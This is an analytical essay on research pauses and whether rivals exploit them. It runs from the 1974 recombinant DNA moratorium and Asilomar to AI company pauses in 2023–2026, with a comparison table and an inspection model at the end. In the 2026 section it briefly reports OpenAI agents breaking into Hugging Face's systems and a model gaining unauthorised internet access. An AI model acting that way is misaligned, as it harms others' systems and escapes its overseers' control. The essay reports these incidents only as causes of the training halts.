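In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A bacterium that absorbs this DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may make whatever the foreign genes encode. The pause lasted seven months, until a conference replaced it with safety rules. The rivals who observed it were laboratories competing to publish first, not governments.

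### One laboratory stops first

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and then voluntarily postponed the experiment.

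This restraint was unilateral, and it set Mertz back. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to get bacteria to copy DNA from a frog. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes this as the kind of experiment that Mertz could not perform because of the safety concerns. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, and the patents eventually went to Cohen and Boyer. They did Mertz no wrong, since they had promised nobody anything and had worked with different DNA, but she had lost her chance to be first. Berg lost less, since he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980.

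### The Berg letter

The new experiments worried other biologists. At a conference in June 1973, after Boyer had described his work, someone remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA they liked. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg recalled that Norton Zinder, a member of the group, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

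They did so in a letter to the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted the experiments like this:

| Experiment | What the signers asked |
|---|---|
| Giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain does not already have | Defer |
| Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or viruses | Defer |
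| Joining DNA from animals to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria | Weigh carefully before starting |

The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop such DNA from spreading. The signers also asked for an international meeting early the next year and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, all signed, so the signers included several of the people best placed to do the experiments.

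Some British scientists were annoyed because the version printed in *Nature* had lost a few words and seemed to ban long-standing research on natural resistance to antibiotics. But Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped an experiment already under way, promised not to start any of the other kind, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

### Matching precautions to risks

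About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Watson wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that any recommendations would become law.

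Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. The scientists no longer had to choose between allowing everything and allowing nothing. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, pressed for a further safeguard, which was to use specially weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the resulting scheme:

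| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the bacterium more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine sprays |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
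| High | Organisms that could seriously harm people or the environment if they escaped | Air locks, showers, treated waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from the most dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, large-scale work with harmful products | Defer |

On the third evening the lawyers described lawsuits, liability and the government agencies that might step in. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it wrote its guidelines, thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning a large majority of them agreed to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Four or five voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

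Within a day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments waited well beyond February 1975 because scientists were still developing bacteria that met the rules. The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, after specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen.

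### Who kept to it

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for a presidential bioethics commission, likewise knows of no violation before the NIH rules took over. In Britain, the Medical Research Council went further than the letter and essentially banned the experiments it mentioned. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, so the public was wary of risk. A company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice that it supplied them on the understanding that customers would not use them for the deferred experiments.

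Evidence from other countries is thinner, and nobody inspected laboratories anywhere. But scientists had little to gain from cheating in secret, because they earned credit by publishing, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. This reasoning does not extend to the Soviet weapons programme, which wanted dangerous microbes and kept its results secret, so Western biologists would not have heard what it did in those seven months.

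Cases at Harvard Medical School and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested the NIH guidelines once they were in force. Charles Thomas of Harvard thought the dangers were imaginary and said so. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators found muddled paperwork but no unsafe work. The NIH still held up his funding for this research for five months. His case is evidence of compliance, because he despised the rules and by all accounts followed them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a UCLA physician, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. Cook-Deegan considers this the only deliberate violation. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

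In the third case, Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, two young researchers in San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not finished approving. Ullrich was trying to isolate the rat insulin gene.

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | An NIH committee provisionally approves the carrier, but the director still has to certify it |
| 4 February | A laboratory meeting hears that the carrier is not certified |
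| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has isolated the gene |
| 19 March | He destroys the bacteria that contain it |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies a different carrier, which he uses to repeat the work |
| 23 May | His superiors announce the result without mentioning the breach |
| 7 July | The NIH certifies the original carrier |
| 30 September | *Science* reveals the breach |

Cook-Deegan accepts that the breach began as a misunderstanding. Ullrich had thought approval meant certification, and overstretched offices often passed on such decisions by telephone. But he finished the work almost four weeks after learning of the mistake. A deputy director of the NIH had discussed the problem with Ullrich's department head in March, but the public did not hear of it for another six months. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

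### What a rival could gain

The San Francisco group probably gained some time by not waiting. It announced its result only five weeks after the NIH certified the second carrier, and having already done the experiment once must have helped. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning this speed and that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar work. But the San Francisco group had also thrown away a successful experiment and repeated it with a carrier that Cook-Deegan calls technically inferior and less safe. The breach therefore gained the group weeks or perhaps months, some of which it lost by repeating the experiment to comply with the rule.

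A local moratorium also handicapped Harvard. From the summer of 1976 until February 1977, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, while laboratories in California could continue. This was closer to the situation that opponents of a pause describe, because one party's own government stopped its work while its competitor continued and could benefit without cheating.

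Human insulin was the bigger prize, and in 1978 Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, became the first to make it in bacteria. The company used a method that the NIH guidelines treated as less hazardous, and as a private company it was not legally bound by them anyway. Harvard's Walter Gilbert, working on the natural human gene, had to take his team to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed. But Yi thinks safety rules only partly determined who won, and *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes Genentech's commercial success to a difference in goals between the company and the university departments.

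By then, money had changed how outsiders saw the competition. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported doubts about possible shortcuts when one of the competing groups already had a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly. Yi argues that the races after Asilomar, including the San Francisco breach, provide little evidence that anyone was effectively controlling the technology. That seems too harsh, because the researchers did destroy their bacteria, Gilbert did go to England, and regulation burdened some competitors more than others.

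No country appears to have gained from the pause itself. American laboratories observed it and still led the industry that followed. The pause delayed two kinds of experiment by seven months, and the National Library of Medicine says that progress slowed only briefly. The years of strict guidelines were a greater burden, because they required special laboratories and led scientists to postpone work or do it abroad. Later evidence showed that many of the precautions had been unnecessary, but scientists could not have known that in 1974. Some at Asilomar also feared that governments would ban the research if biologists did nothing, and the Cambridge council's actions soon showed that this was plausible. If they were right, the pause may have prevented a longer delay.

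### Why the pause held

Agreement was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments. Many of their leaders knew one another, and some had written the letter. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the work in the United States and supported some European laboratories too. Researchers knew they could lose their funding if they angered it, though it never had to make that threat during the pause.

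The signers also asked for very little. Most research could continue, the next step was a meeting only months away, and scientists knew what would allow the deferred work to resume. Cook-Deegan compares this with motor racing, where asking drivers "to hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" is very different from permanently limiting every engine. He thinks scientists would have broken the later guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

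Scientists also had their own reasons to stop. If a dangerous microbe escaped, it would infect the people in the laboratory first. Many of those entering the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and some of them realised it. For those who were worried, the pause resembled a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back as long as the others do. Watson and others who came to think the danger was imaginary no longer had that reason to stop, and they would have been the most likely to break the pause if it had dragged on.

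Commercial money was scarce in 1974. Stanford filed its patent application during the pause, and Yi notes that Berg and Morrow already knew of the effort. But there was no product and no company racing to sell one. By the San Francisco breach three years later, Genentech existed and insulin was the obvious target. The timing does not prove that money caused the breach, since Ullrich and Seeburg also wanted the scientific credit.

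### What Asilomar left out

The organisers chose the participants largely from their own professional circles. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and a member of the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come. He suggested a younger member instead, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

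David Baltimore, a biologist on the organising committee, opened the Asilomar meeting by limiting it to laboratory hazards, which excluded the questions of whether scientists should alter genes at all and how to keep the techniques out of weapons programmes. Critics whom Yi cites call this a technocratic approach that treated a social question as one of laboratory safety, and one participant later complained that the meeting had done little or nothing about the effect of big business on universities. Critics also rightly noted that the people setting the rules wanted to do the experiments, and that some stood to profit from them.

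The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, because people who disagreed about capitalism or the ethics of altering human beings could still agree about safety measures such as air locks. But disputes over the excluded questions continued. Residents and dissenting scientists fought over the research in Cambridge, Ann Arbor and elsewhere, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate it, none of which passed. The NIH committee, at first made up only of scientists, later added public members. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the secret Soviet programme, though it might have led more biologists to wonder whether such a programme existed.

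### Bird flu, edited embryos and mirror life

Influenza researchers imitated the 1974 pause most closely. News broke late in 2011 that groups in Rotterdam and Madison, Wisconsin, had each made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers declared a 60-day pause in such work. They extended it while governments considered new rules, and ended it in January 2013. Like the biologists of 1974, they were few, knew each other well and depended on public money, and no one is known to have broken the pause.

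The American government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped funding new research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of such proposals. Laboratories abroad that did not use American money could continue this work throughout. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause's definition did not cover a bat coronavirus project it was funding, which was partly carried out in Wuhan. Critics later disputed that decision.

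In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, openly defied this position in November 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and raised no public alarm, which shows that a close professional community does not always expose a breach in time.

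He gained little from it. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then added a specific offence to its criminal law. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, had already called for a formal moratorium on editing that children would inherit. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but in 2025 American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. Commercial pressure may test the restraint more than one scientist's ambition did.

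The calls against mirror life come much earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Human, animal and plant defences might not recognise them, and natural predators might not control them. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the signers had worked towards creating mirror bacteria and gave it up.

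In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror organisms. Neither that recommendation nor the scientists' appeal is legally binding. Researchers have since argued about which preliminary work to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could be useful as medicines and do not pose the same danger as the organisms. The scientists' promise not to make mirror organisms has not yet been tested, because nobody is able to make one.

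### Scientific and commercial rivals

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They discussed several subjects that the original organisers had set aside, including biological weapons. AI was one of the five main themes, though the discussions dealt mainly with its use in biology. The meeting offered AI researchers a model of broader consultation than the 1975 conference but weaker agreement, because it produced a collection of separate appeals instead of a single set of rules.

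*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) presents Asilomar as a solution for AI companies, none of which wants to slow down unless they all do. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary from September 2026, is more doubtful, arguing that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* cites Berg's observation that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and so could meet and voice their opinions. It adds that most AI scientists work for private companies.

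Secrecy explains part of the difference between scientific and commercial rivals. A scientist has to publish to get credit for a result, and publishing reveals the breach. A company can profit from a method without explaining it, and its investors lose money while it waits. In the repeated game, companies gain more from cheating, and their rivals take longer to detect it.

Companies in biology did not always cheat. In the late 1970s, firms that received no federal grants generally followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and some submitted their plans for review. They had reason to, since Congress was considering legislation and an accident could have ruined a young company. Commercial rivalry also helped to expose the San Francisco breach more fully. When the University of California sued Eli Lilly over the insulin patent, Lilly had money at stake and investigated more thoroughly than the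 university or NIH had. Its lawyers obtained laboratory records and testimony, and a federal judge's decision in 1995 cast doubt on what the university and NIH investigators had concluded in 1977. The case was still on appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could pose great risks. But that model relied on the NIH, which could enforce its guidelines without a new law by withholding grants. Private money could quickly weaken that leverage, as Genentech's investors showed within a few years.

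## Pauses by AI companies, 2023–2026

Private companies do most of the leading work in AI, so their pauses are a fairly direct test of whether commercial rivals can hold back. The first public request for a pause came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model. In an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with threats to humanity, the signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and said that governments should otherwise impose one (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market (Future of Life Institute, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, 2023).

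The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists among the letter's signatories Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as a response to it. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later claimed beat GPT-4 on most tests.

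Musk was starting a competitor to OpenAI at the time. He had registered X.AI on 9 March, two weeks before the letter. He announced plans for a chatbot in April, launched the company publicly in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. The company itself said Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so he trained nothing that the proposed pause would have forbidden. The signatories had set the limit at the level of the leading model, which would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while everyone behind it caught up. Musk stood to gain from that whatever his reasons for signing, and so did Mostaque, whose company released some much smaller language models in April.

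The companies declined a request for mutual restraint, and none held back on its own. Because no company had promised anything, none could break a promise or exploit a rival's.

### Anthropic's promise and its replacement

Six months later Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, did make a unilateral promise, which applied regardless of other companies' actions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

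Anthropic gave up this promise on 24 February 2026. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because Anthropic acted on a forecast, the change is good evidence of what one leading firm expected its rivals to do, but it does not show that any rival had taken advantage of the promise.

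The company also had reasons that had little to do with rivals. Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Its earlier safeguards had been manageable, but it thought a single company might be unable to implement the next ones. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible".

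In place of the old promise, the company made three that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a model as capable as its own | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All those with highly capable models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
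| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, the case opponents of a pause worry about most. In that case, Anthropic no longer promises to stop. As in the stag hunt, it will hold back only if it is confident that the others will. Such confidence needs evidence, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell which row applies. The July 2026 version of the policy still contains the appendix on competitors.

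Anthropic abandoned the commitment openly. It announced the change on the day it took effect and published its reasons, so any competitor could adjust at once.

### The halts of 2026

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, stating that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for groundwork that would make a slowdown possible, not for an immediate slowdown.

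Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that year. OpenAI did so after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July and another of its models gained unauthorised internet access in September. Anthropic did so after less severe incidents of its own. Most of the halts affected one of two stages of training, pretraining or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model then improves by attempting tasks and having its results scored.

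| Company | What stopped | When, or for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
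| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, according to reports on 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the two August halts, and OpenAI gave the date the large run restarted in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed its summer halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra, based on unnamed sources, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

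Neither company stopped all its research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August. Anthropic's smaller internal projects also continued during its delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that these projects would make up for some of the lost time. Both companies were in effect hedging, because research done during a halt lets a company start its next large run from a better position.

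Outsiders often learned late that a pause had started or ended. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in August, when it had already resumed some of the work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the end of the September pause, but BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards and had not promised to tell anyone when it did. But a rival that had paused in solidarity and was waiting for news would have lost three weeks.

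Anthropic's delay was the longest, and the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei announced it on 30 November, nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. He said he would extend it if by January he was not satisfied with security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. For a trial period, when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help improve the next generation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented all these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

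### What rivals did in the meantime

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes a process in which a developer stops certain work when its model fails a safety evaluation, and other developers are told and stop related work too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic instead paused separately. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, likened that August to a motor race under a caution flag, an image Cook-Deegan had used for the recombinant DNA pause. The comparison is inexact because a caution flag requires every driver to hold position, and no AI developer was under such a requirement.

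Rivals kept releasing models. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (August 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026), two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile Freedom Bunker commentary on Amodei's proposals.

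Each of these launches came before the public knew of the pause in question, which weakens the case that rivals were exploiting the pauses. OpenAI disclosed its August halt on the 18th and its September one around the 25th, and Amodei disclosed his on 30 November. Training also takes far longer than any of these pauses lasted. The statistician William Fithian, interviewed by Nautilus, estimates that OpenAI needed four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A rival could still shorten its final tests to launch during a competitor's pause, and the launch dates can't rule that out. Showing exploitation would take evidence that a rival changed its release schedule, or that customers or staff moved because of a pause, and no public evidence of either has appeared.

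The pauses set the companies back. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks without any progress would have used up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. The actual loss was smaller because research continued.

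The delays were also partly mutual, though nobody had agreed to them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice, for a total of 25 days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks or more. The two kinds of delay are not equivalent, but they offset each other to some extent, so the companies best placed to gain were those that did not slow down. Google is the obvious candidate. Meta's position is less clear. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, while pointing out that Meta had held a model back.

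Rivals were more willing to match Anthropic's offer of inspection than its delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman and Musk said they agreed with Amodei, and OpenAI also pledged to admit outside evaluators.

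Evaluators could supply the verification that every earlier company pause had lacked. By December, however, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality". Both companies had let evaluators in, but gave them less access than employees have, to protect trade secrets. Within hours of Amodei announcing his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but she mentions no matching delay.

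### The suspicion of self-interest

Critics suspect that the leading companies slow down when it suits them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a related charge when Amodei published his November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argued that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, would let the incumbents write the regulations and shut out newcomers. Amodei wants his proposed law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small firms but still burden a newcomer about to catch up.

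The timing also attracted suspicion. In September Homeland Security Newswire noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of planned share listings. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. But shareholders usually want new models sooner. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* links the 14-day waiting period to their influence. That period is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

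A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic gave up anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, that the company would be risking its reputation for a very small gain, and that moving so many researchers to safety work is expensive. One of them also suspected that Anthropic risked little by waiting because Chinese companies had begun to fall behind. If so, the delay was sincere but is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival close behind.

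In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party, since his objection about authoritarian states would not apply to it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices. An evaluator with access to the company's training schedule could check the delay by establishing whether Anthropic had really been ready to start in November.

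## What separates restraint that held from restraint that was exploited

The cases differ on almost every factor people cite to explain them, including whether anyone signed a treaty, whether anyone could verify compliance, and how evenly matched the parties were.

| Case | Promise | Means of checking | Detection lag | Outcome | Rival's gain | Restrained party's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
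| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Binding, mutual | Attachés, spies, published plans | Short for guns; excess weight mostly missed | Circumvention by all; secret breaches on weight; open abandonment by Japan | Heavier cruisers, ships ready for conversion | British capacity to make armour and heavy gun mountings |
| Versailles limits on the German navy, 1919–1935 | Binding, imposed on Germany | Inspectors until 1927, then attachés and press | Short, but the Allies did little | Secret breach | A quick start on submarines | None directly; the Allies had no matching limit |
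| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | None made | Fallout, under a proposed ban | Weeks, by estimate | No restraint to judge | At worst a five-month lead, by York's estimate | None |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Not binding, parallel declarations | Instruments outside the country | None for explosions; five months or more for preparations | Hedging, then open abandonment | About eight months' head start in atmospheric tests | No lasting disadvantage |
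| Limited Test Ban Treaty, from 1963 | Binding, mutual | Each side's own instruments | Usually short | Honored, with testing moved underground | None shown | None shown |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1976–1990 | Signed but unratified, mutual | Seismology | No clear breach | Apparently honored | None shown | None shown |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–1987 | Not binding, unilateral | Seismology | No breach | Honored, then openly ended | About 25 American tests, no visible advantage | About 40 tests |
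| Test halts since the 1990s | Mostly not binding, parallel | International monitoring network | Over five years, if the charge against China is true | Mostly honored, but disputed | Unknown | None shown |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Binding, mutual | None | 14½ years | Secret Soviet breach | A monopoly it never used | Expertise, mostly through neglect |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1975 | Not binding, mutual | Publication of results | No known breach | Honored | None | Seven months on two kinds of experiment |
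| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Not binding, unilateral | None | No known breach | Openly abandoned before it applied | None shown | None |
| AI company pauses, 2026 | Not binding, unilateral, partly overlapping | Very little | Rivals had promised nothing | Apparently honored | None shown | Weeks of progress at most |

The dozen cases in the table are too few for statistics, and the same two countries appear in half of them. But they include exceptions to each of the usual explanations.

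### Checking and its price

Verification deters a party that wants to cheat while appearing to comply, but it does much less to stop one that is willing to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and suffered the largest secret breach. The Soviet Union tested in September 1961 even though everyone could detect the tests. Parties did not always cheat when there were no inspectors, however. Biologists kept to the recombinant DNA pause, and Russia's official list shows no secret tests during the moratorium of 1958–1961.

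Rivals seldom agree to inspections, which is odd if inspections help at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from this puzzle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle save money by negotiating the result that an arms race would produce. Fear of cheating can't be the whole obstacle, they argue, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. The problem is that inspectors would also see more than whether the state is complying.

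In their model, state B can arm and state A watches. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself, because B then demands a larger share. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward on discovering an attempt. B keeps its promise if

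d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The discount factor, d, works as it did in the calculation of detection lags. S is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

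Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together, and d is 0.9. Conflict would leave A with 6 and B with 3, so S is 1. A newly armed B would have 8, so G is 5. If k is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, A must be able to detect about 20 percent of failed attempts. If B can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, A must be able to detect 72 percent.

A's spies and satellites may be good enough for this. If so, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, and what they learn may make attacking B more attractive. With the faster arming, a deal is possible only if inspections raise A's value from conflict from 6 to no more than about 6.2. Above that, no division of the 10 will both keep A from attacking and keep B from expelling the inspectors and arming. So a deal can fail even though both states would prefer it to a race.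 If inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much B was tempted to cheat.

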